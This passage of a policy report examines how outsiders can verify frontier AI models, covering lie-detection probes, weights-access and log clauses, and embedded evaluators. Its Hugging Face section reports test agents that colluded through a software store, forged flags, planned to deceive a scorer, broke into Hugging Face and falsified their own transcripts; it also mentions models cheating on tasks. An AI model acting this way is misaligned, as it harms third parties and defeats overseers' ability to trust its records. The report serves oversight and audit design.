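The three tasks were to measure how differently a model treats two groups, to spot swapped responses and to detect lies. The lie detection task used replies from four language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion weights. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

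| Task | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group gap (1,650 small classifiers) | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped responses (1,500 small classifiers) | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
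| Lies (four language models) | Score rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 |

The score is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.50 is no better than chance. Looking inside the model adds little for the group gap because that gap is a property of the model's outputs. A swapped response looks plausible from outside, so a probe given only the model's final prediction did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it was allowed.

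In lie detection, queries could partly replace access to a model's hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the average score was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 that probes reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it was 0.98. The layer nearest the output was the one that mattered, so a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit while exposing very little of the model.

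These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often lowered the scores on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An inspector looking for deception won't know in advance what form it takes, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

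The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and the researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor would not. A better method might also get more out of the same access. More importantly for a weights clause, the deepest access they tested was reading activations. The researchers did not let the auditor fine-tune a model, examine its weights directly or read its training data, so their finding of diminishing returns does not cover those kinds of access.

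Evidence on these deeper forms of access comes from an auditing game, in which teams look for a flaw that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. Goyal and colleagues report that in a 2025 game, a team with the weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while the team limited to an API (a connection for sending queries and receiving answers) did not. The result supports deeper access, but a single comparison could reflect the teams' skill or luck, and it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed. If the data made the difference, outside-the-box access might have been enough without the weights. EleutherAI, a research group, describes one way to grant such access, in which an outside evaluator practised on imitation data and then analysed a developer's private training data through OpenMined's software.

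### Developers' objections

Developers fear that deeper access will lead to theft of the weights. Casper and colleagues reply that the weights need never leave the developer's servers, and that audits can be about as safe as existing practice. Their argument is persuasive when the company and the auditor are under the same legal system. But a non-disclosure agreement does much less to constrain an inspector who reports to a foreign intelligence service, so a treaty would have to rely on controlling what inspectors can take out of the room.

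Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor can remember them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But a company chooses its employees and gets years of work from them, while an auditor adds to the risk and may report unwelcome findings. Companies have also objected to giving access on principle. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI law, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to its source code.

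Distillation means training a new model to imitate another's outputs. It doesn't require the weights, so refusing white-box access doesn't prevent it, and any paying customer could attempt it. But an auditor may see an unreleased model, its full written reasoning or a version without refusals, none of which customers get. Offering more queries in place of access to hidden layers increases the risk, because it gives the auditor more outputs to train on. The 3,000 transcripts in the lie-detection task are so few that this hardly matters, but an agreement should cap the number of outputs and forbid training on them.

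Brundage and colleagues rank audits in four levels by how much assurance they provide. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Companies that want to reassure customers can start at a lower level, but rivals making a treaty have to assume that the other side may cheat.

### What a weights clause would need to specify

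For the US-China example, with illustrative figures, the clause might read:

1. This clause covers every model from a declared run and every later version that anyone makes from its weights.
2. For each model, inspectors may send up to 100,000 queries, read output probabilities and activations, and fine-tune the model. They shall have 20 working days and 10,000 chip-hours.
3. Inspectors shall work in a facility that both states have secured. They may not keep a copy of the weights, and no more than one megabyte of checked results may leave each day.
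4. The laboratory shall keep the exact weights tested for two years. It shall not record the inspectors' questions, and neither side may train a model on what it learns from the test.
5. The secretariat shall record a hash of the weights, software, instructions, tools and filters. Inspectors may compare it with the hash of any copy running in a declared data centre.
6. A finding lapses when the hash changes. A short repeat test is enough after compression or minor fine-tuning, but further training above 1% of the original operations requires a full one.
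7. A laboratory may object to a particular operation within two days, but must offer another way to answer the same question.

The fifth item works only for copies that inspectors know about. A laboratory could submit one model for testing and run a more capable one on undeclared chips, and no hash would reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect intelligence agencies to notice some secret models from their economic or military effects. They think the use of such models for cyber operations or further AI development would be hard to detect, and a rival government would have particular reason to worry about both uses.

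## Evaluation logs and training records

Inspectors who test a model themselves learn how it behaves at the time of the inspection. To check tests the laboratory ran earlier, they need its evaluation logs, which must contain enough detail for an outsider to recalculate the results.

### What a stranger needs to check a result

Suppose a laboratory reports that its model broke into 12 of 40 test programs, or 30%. The figure could be accurate and still mislead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the designers of ExploitGym, a real test of this kind, think 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. If 14 of the laboratory's 40 tasks were impossible, its model solved 12 of the other 26, or 46%. The number of attempts also affects the score. A model that succeeds in one of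 every ten attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five, so a laboratory that reports only the best of five attempts makes the model's success rate look about four times as high.

An evaluation log should include every attempt, even those that failed or were stopped early. For each attempt, it should give the model version, instructions, tools, computing budget and scoring program, and say whether the model's filters were on. It should also include a full transcript, with the time of each action and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts.

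Without transcripts, an inspector can't tell whether a model completed a task legitimately or cheated. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported 19 runs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous version. The comparison is rough because METR did not check both models in the same way.

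Inspectors need training records to find out why a model behaves as it does. These records consist of the code, data, checkpoints and rules for rewarding some behaviours over others. Anthropic, for example, scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff then did a basic check of those by hand.

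Monitoring records cover models in use by customers or the developer's staff. They show behaviour that testers did not anticipate, but they are often incomplete and may contain private conversations. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If monitors see a random 10% of sessions, they have a 35% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in ten sessions.

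### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. To pass, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in Artifactory, the store they installed software from. Between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

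Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flags, but they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a forgery. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so a forged flag would have passed. The agents set out to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. One agent found working passwords on 10 July, another was running its own code on Hugging Face's servers by the next afternoon, and about 700 agents joined in.

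This account comes from two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their six days at OpenAI's offices fell into three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The seven agreed questions were:

1. Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
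4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's investigation. They also excluded events after 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date.

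The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, a copy of the message board, and answers from nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers too.

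These records let them answer most of the seven questions in some detail. The transcripts showed that agents knew the attack was outside their task, and that a few considered alerting a human but none did. But transcripts of past behaviour couldn't show whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finding that out would have required new experiments on the model, and tracing the behaviour to particular training runs would have required training records. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an investigation covering such causes could take weeks or months.

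The message board let the investigators check whether the transcripts they had were complete. It was a by-product of a software store, not an evaluation log, so a right limited to evaluation logs would not have covered it.

### Selected records

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this selection by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

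For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only on this visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A selection made in good faith had left them with a seriously incomplete picture, and a developer with something to hide could give investigators a much worse one.

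The remedy is to require the developer to keep every record and give inspectors a full index, so that inspectors can choose which records to examine. The index would list each run's model version, start and end times, and length. Storage is cheap because 40,000 transcripts of five million tokens each, at four bytes a token, would fill about 800 gigabytes.

Like any declaration, the index can be incomplete, so inspectors need a separate source to check it against, such as the message board in this case or the compute records in a treaty. A full index also reveals what a laboratory is working on, even if inspectors never open a transcript. Requiring a laboratory to keep records can't recover activity that its systems never saved. When OpenAI's software reset an agent's working environment, it erased the most recent part of that agent's transcript, and the investigators estimate that these resets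 removed 3% to 4% of the agents' activity from the record.

### Altered records

Tamper-evident storage makes later changes to a log detectable. Each new entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing entry 500 would change the hash of every entry after it. If the developer also sends the latest hash to an outside body every hour, it can't rewrite earlier entries without causing a mismatch with the hashes that body holds.

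OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator powers over the computers that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but couldn't rule it out. A hash of the board sent to an outside body on 13 July would have shown whether anything had changed since.

A hash can show that a log entry was changed after it was written, but not that it was false to begin with. The agents learned to intercept their own commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found such falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were obvious, small-scale tests, though the investigators acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

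To guard against this, the recorder has to be out of the model's reach. Some agents edited the logs in their own working environments, but this didn't affect the transcripts because a separate mechanism recorded them. METR's *Updates* summarise its October 2026 argument that developers should treat such recording tools as security-critical infrastructure. In the same month, METR and Redwood employees reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after trying to defeat it for three weeks. Rival states would also both have to trust the recording device.

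### More records than anyone can read

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens, and about 160 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

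These agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One described a malicious change to a Hugging Face code repository without making clear that it was deceptive. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt as saying their output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them.

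Using several models from different developers would reduce the risk that one model's errors or loyalties distort the findings. METR recommended this to Anthropic for important reviews, along with human checks.

Random sampling gives people a manageable amount to check. If 7% of transcripts contain a falsification, a random sample of 30 has an 89% chance of including at least one. But if only one transcript among 1,300 holds the decisive evidence, the sample has only a 2% chance of including it. Even 30 transcripts of five million tokens each would take one reader nearly four years, so inspectors would have to sample passages, which can be hard to understand out of context. It is probably best to have an AI search for rare events and have people check both what it finds and a random sample of the rest.

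Nobody has measured how much these kinds of log access help. Goyal and colleagues suggest their method for simulating audits could extend to logs, but they did not test this.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer can avoid reading a large volume of raw records by examining the developer's own account instead. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report, an internal critique, sample data from its tests and written answers to questions.

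METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions in an assurance checklist, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability or seen it deliberately perform badly in tests. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist, but Anthropic's answers remain confidential.

One item concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where monitors look for them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR sent a precise written question asking for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. But METR couldn't verify the figures it received on training compute, and it managed to interview only one employee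 to check the answers.

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its March 2026 review of the report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March drafts, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment was flawed and had probably overstated the model's skill at covert tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere, which it could have looked for if it had had the full logs.

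METR's May 2026 review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automated research, was more critical. METR judged the evidence inadequate and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on its own tests of the model.

The reviewers could therefore judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they had much less ability to check whether that evidence was true and complete. The Hugging Face investigators had no mandate to judge OpenAI's conclusions in this way. They could check whether OpenAI's evidence was true and complete for one incident over a few days, but only because OpenAI kept agreeing to supply more data. Neither arrangement gave the outsiders a right to choose records from a full index.

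### What a log clause would need to specify

The wording below would suit either a treaty or a contract with an outside evaluator. The figures are illustrative.

| Point to settle | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Records covered | All evaluation logs, training records and monitoring records for the model, and the records of any shared system through which its copies could communicate |
| Contents | Each evaluation log shall contain every attempt, with the model version, settings, tools, full transcript, time of each action, scoring program and score |
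| Retention | The developer shall keep evaluation logs and training records for two years, and monitoring records for 90 days |
| Index | The developer shall list every run within a day of its start, and inspectors may compare the list with compute records |
| Integrity | A recorder that the model can't reach shall write the logs, and the developer shall send their latest hash to an outside body every hour |
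| Selection | Inspectors may choose any records from the index, at random or for a stated reason |
| Reading | Inspectors shall have 20 working days, enough computing time to search all the records, and a choice of AI models from at least two developers |
| Incidents | After a serious incident, the developer shall stop all deletion and keep the model in a form that inspectors can query |
| Gaps | The developer shall explain any missing or altered record within ten days, and inspectors shall report any gap it can't explain |

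## Inspection teams and their working access

The investigators who went to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had six days, couldn't search the company's systems themselves, and depended on its staff for every transcript. Working terms like these can matter as much as which records a team may open. They cover who joins the team, who may reject a member, what legal protection and equipment members have, who accompanies them, how long they stay, and whether they may talk to staff in private.

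### What treaties give an inspector

An inspection agreement can set rules for nominating inspectors and for the host's right to reject them. Under New START, each side gave the other a list of inspectors in advance and chose teams of up to ten from that list. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the secretariat proposes inspectors, and a member state has 30 days to reject any of them in writing. It can also reject an inspector later, but not after receiving notice of an inspection that the inspector is due to join. A state can therefore keep out someone it suspects of spying, but it can't delay an inspection by objecting to the team.

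In the US-China example, each government would probably reject any proposed inspector with links to the other's intelligence services. It might also reject people who had worked for a rival laboratory, which would exclude many of those who know how large training runs work. A cap on refusals, such as one name in five, would stop either government from using refusals to choose the other's inspectors.

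Inspectors need protection from arrest and search, partly because a host that reads their notes learns what they suspect. The convention gives them much the same personal immunity as diplomats and protects their papers, samples and equipment. Evaluators inside a company are protected only by their contract, and the company can end their access if it thinks they have disclosed a secret.

Chemical weapons inspectors bring their own approved instruments, which the host may examine on arrival. By contrast, in an OpenAI pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's monitoring of AI agents, and the two used devices issued by OpenAI that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This protects the company's files. But a host that owns the device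 may be able to see what the evaluator searches for and prepare for the next question, so a computer that both sides have examined would be fairer.

OpenAI also had escorts accompany the two researchers on site. Escorts keep inspectors away from unrelated work and can help them find documents, but they discourage everyone else in the room from speaking freely.

### Resident inspection and managed access

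Inspectors stayed longest under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, living beside the plants at Votkinsk and in Utah for thirteen years. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so a team that came every few months could have missed a banned missile leaving the plant.

The resident inspectors watched the perimeter and the gate, checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile, and could have up to eight missile canisters opened each year, but they did not roam the factory. A very long stay with such narrow access worked because a missile is too big to leave unnoticed. A model's weights can leave a laboratory through a cable, so resident inspectors would learn little by watching an AI company's entrance. They would have to work inside, with access to the code, records and staff, which the host would find much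 harder to accept.

Inspectors who have spent months in a laboratory know what an ordinary week looks like and may notice when a project disappears from the schedule. But they may also become friendly with their hosts and reluctant to embarrass them. Staggered terms would help balance experience against this risk. If six inspectors serve two years each and three are replaced every year, the team always has three who know the systems and three who arrived more recently.

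Managed access is entry under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers, and restrict sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. An AI laboratory could let one member of a team read its training code in a closed room and answer agreed questions for the others. The other members would have to trust that person's judgement, so both governments would need to accept the choice of inspector.

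### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring them in, and Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models.

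The comparison below draws on Reuters for the Anthropic arrangement. For OpenAI, it draws on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the company's terms at length, and takes further details from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

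| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo; in many cases OpenAI approves each team member |
| Length | Reuters mentions no end date | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Systems opened | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | A different selection for each assessor |
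| Closed or withheld | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | For Apollo, whatever OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Internal messaging | Reuters doesn't mention it | No access to Slack, where staff discuss their work |

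Anthropic defines METR's access by comparison with that of its own risk teams instead of listing systems. METR should therefore be able to use a new database as soon as those teams can, which suits an investigation whose direction nobody can predict. But if Anthropic restricted what its risk teams see, METR's access would shrink too. A contract could prevent this by setting METR's access at the time of signing as the minimum.

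Accounts differ on whether METR's researchers can see customer data, privileged information and model architecture. Reuters reports that all three are off limits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, lists them as things Anthropic may ask METR to remove from publications. If the limit applies only to publication, evaluators can still use the information in their assessments. The difference matters most for architecture, because a design that moves more of a model's reasoning out of its written chain of thought would make that text a poorer guide to what the model intends.

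METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations, and those in the middle tier receive more information. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The scheme lets a new evaluator earn trust before it sees the most sensitive material. But Anthropic decides who moves up, so evaluators that hope to do so have a reason not to displease the company.

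OpenAI divides the work by subject. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI gives Apollo access to selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.

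METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

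Goodfire will use its tools for studying the inside of models to monitor training runs and help debug them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but its inclusion in the same announcement is not a reason to count it as an audit.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

Critics say that OpenAI has not delivered the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. She compared the assessors' position to that of an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's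 primary function. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR (in a report republished by Boise State Public Radio) that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and can obtain formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

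The critics are right that the access falls short of Altman's pledge. An employee doesn't need permission to start a conversation with a colleague, and in its reply OpenAI discusses how useful the access is and how it might grow, but not whether it matches what Altman promised. OpenAI may still have kept its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments support those commitments. The Accord specifies no access, so much weaker terms than these would satisfy it.

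The contrast with Anthropic is also smaller than it first appears, because only METR has employee-like access at Anthropic. Apollo's six people, who have access to unreleased models and training data at OpenAI, appear to have much more to work with than SecureBio has at Anthropic. The weakness of OpenAI's design is the gaps between the teams' assignments. If Apollo looks at covert behaviour, Transluce at alignment tests and METR at a single training run, nobody may be responsible for finding problems in how managers decide to release a model. Transluce's planned second stage would cover how test results inform those decisions, but not until early 2027.

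### Private interviews

Employees can point inspectors to records that the inspectors would not have known to request. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Treaties have usually offered less access. Chemical weapons inspectors may interview anyone who works at a facility, but representatives of the inspected state are present and may object to questions they consider irrelevant.

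An approved list of interviewees lets the company decide what evaluators are likely to hear. Suppose 200 people work on a model and four of them know about a serious fault. If evaluators interview ten people at random, they have a 19% chance of reaching at least one of the four. If they interview 60, the chance is 76%. If the company picks the ten, it can exclude all four. It could do this unintentionally by choosing senior staff who are used to speaking for the company.

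Random selection also protects employees who volunteer to talk. If evaluators interview 50 people chosen at random and ten others who asked to see them, the company can't tell who volunteered. Apollo's rule weakens this protection, because an employee outside the list who approaches the team can't have a substantive conversation with it until OpenAI knows.

Even a legal right to private interviews may not produce candid ones. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present, inside or outside Iraq. Many scientists still insisted on a witness or a tape recorder, presumably because they feared a private conversation would look disloyal. In the US-China example, an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a hidden run could face an espionage charge. Both countries would have to exempt such conversations in national law, and staff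 would have to believe the exemption would hold.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really dismissed for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

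Balesni gave a similar account, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. All three warned that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from raising concerns or working with outsiders.

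OpenAI denies that its dismissal of three safety researchers had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express), it says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also says it found a serious breach of trust beyond what their public letter described, but it has not published the details. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

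The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The three may have shared something they shouldn't have, and OpenAI may also have applied its rules more strictly because it disliked their criticism. Either way, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong will probably say less to the next evaluator. The November agreements, with their approved contacts, came about six weeks later.

A better agreement would say in advance what staff may tell an evaluator. It could allow them to share anything relevant with named evaluators, who would owe the company a duty of confidentiality and be liable for leaks. Before dismissing someone over such a conversation, the company would have to show a neutral person that the disclosure fell outside the rule. The clause would not protect an employee who gave the same information to a journalist. Companies might object that evaluators would hear trade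 secrets unrelated to risk. A good definition of "relevant" would reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

In all these arrangements, the company chooses its own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, as saying that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood, for example, stood by their findings on the Hugging Face breach, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions in drafting and redacting the report. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

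An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its permission. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised funding commitments of about $71 million, which should make it easier to refuse a bad contract. But METR needs a company's consent to examine an unreleased model. METR's *Featured Research* labels its evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, whereas METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Those developers publish their weights, so anyone can test the models without asking.

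According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator whose owners could one day sell to the company it assesses risks losing that sale as well as a fee if it reports a harsh finding.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. METR has desks and laptops much as those inspectors do, but it lacks the legal authority that prevents a bank from choosing its examiners or removing them. American national banks pay for their federal supervisor through compulsory fees but don't hire it. A levy on AI developers could work in the same way if a public body assigned the evaluators.

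### Working for rivals

Companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reported in October that the measures under discussion included having a laboratory's employees observe embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The bar could apply to individuals or to whole organisations. In the latter case, METR could not work at OpenAI while six of its staff were at Anthropic.

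A bar on individuals is easier to justify, but it requires more qualified staff, who are scarce. An evaluator with 12 qualified staff that needs six for each company could serve only two companies at once. The bar would also lose some of the benefit of comparing companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information on how they used and monitored those models. Someone who has seen how one company monitors its agents can more easily notice what another has left out. Separate teams could keep part of this benefit by comparing their methods and conclusions without sharing technical details.

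Companies also worry about the security of evaluators' computers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. These incidents help explain why a company would rather issue its own devices to evaluators. A treaty secretariat holding two governments' secrets would attract far more capable attackers.

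### Staffing a public inspectorate

A public body would not need companies' permission, but it would have to compete with them for staff, and they pay several times what treaty inspectors earn. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits its staff to seven years of service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes a brain drain. With about 100 inspectors, at least 14 leave in an average year because of this limit.

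The companies under inspection would be the obvious next employers for AI inspectors. Inspectors in their last year might go easy on a laboratory they hoped to join, and a laboratory that hired one would gain someone who had seen its rivals' work. The inspectorate could bar former staff from such jobs for two years, but few specialists would accept that without compensation. At $500,000 a year, the low end of pay for senior frontier engineers, compensating each year's 14 leavers for two years would cost $14 million. By comparison, the chips in a cluster of 50,000 would cost $1.5 billion at $30,000 each.

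The inspectorate could also borrow specialists from non-profit evaluators for a few months at a time. In the US-China example, China would then have to admit Americans whose usual work depends on the goodwill of American AI companies, and the United States would have to admit their Chinese counterparts.

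## Declarations, notifications and incident channels

Parties to a working agreement send each other reports far more often than they send inspectors. By early 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

The parties to an AI agreement would need declarations, notifications and incident warnings, which differ mainly in how soon the other side has to know.

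| | Declaration | Notification | Incident warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Government, using operators' reports | Government, through an office staffed day and night | The duty officer, without waiting for ministers |
| Content | Everything held on a stated date | One specified event, with its place, time and identifying numbers | What happened, what is still unknown and what the sender is doing about it |
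| Deadline | Fixed dates, usually once or twice a year | Hours or days before or after the event | Hours after discovery |
| Answer | A receipt, then questions about anything that doesn't add up | A receipt, and a question if it conflicts with the declaration | A reply from someone who can act on it |

A declaration can't replace a notification. A 58-day training run that starts on 2 January ends on 1 March, five months before the laboratory would report it in a half-yearly declaration due on 31 July.

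### Treaty models

New START required each country to hand over full data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and to update it every six months. The data listed missiles, launchers and bombers by location, with a unique number for each missile and bomber. Between updates, the two countries notified each other of most changes within five days and gave at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory. An inspector who read the number on a missile could therefore check it against a record that was only days old.

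Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending this information, and the United States later withheld its own. But both said they would continue to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Each country wants the other to recognise a test launch as a test, even when other cooperation has stopped. An AI agreement could likewise put incident warnings in a separate document, so that the warnings continue during a dispute over inspections.

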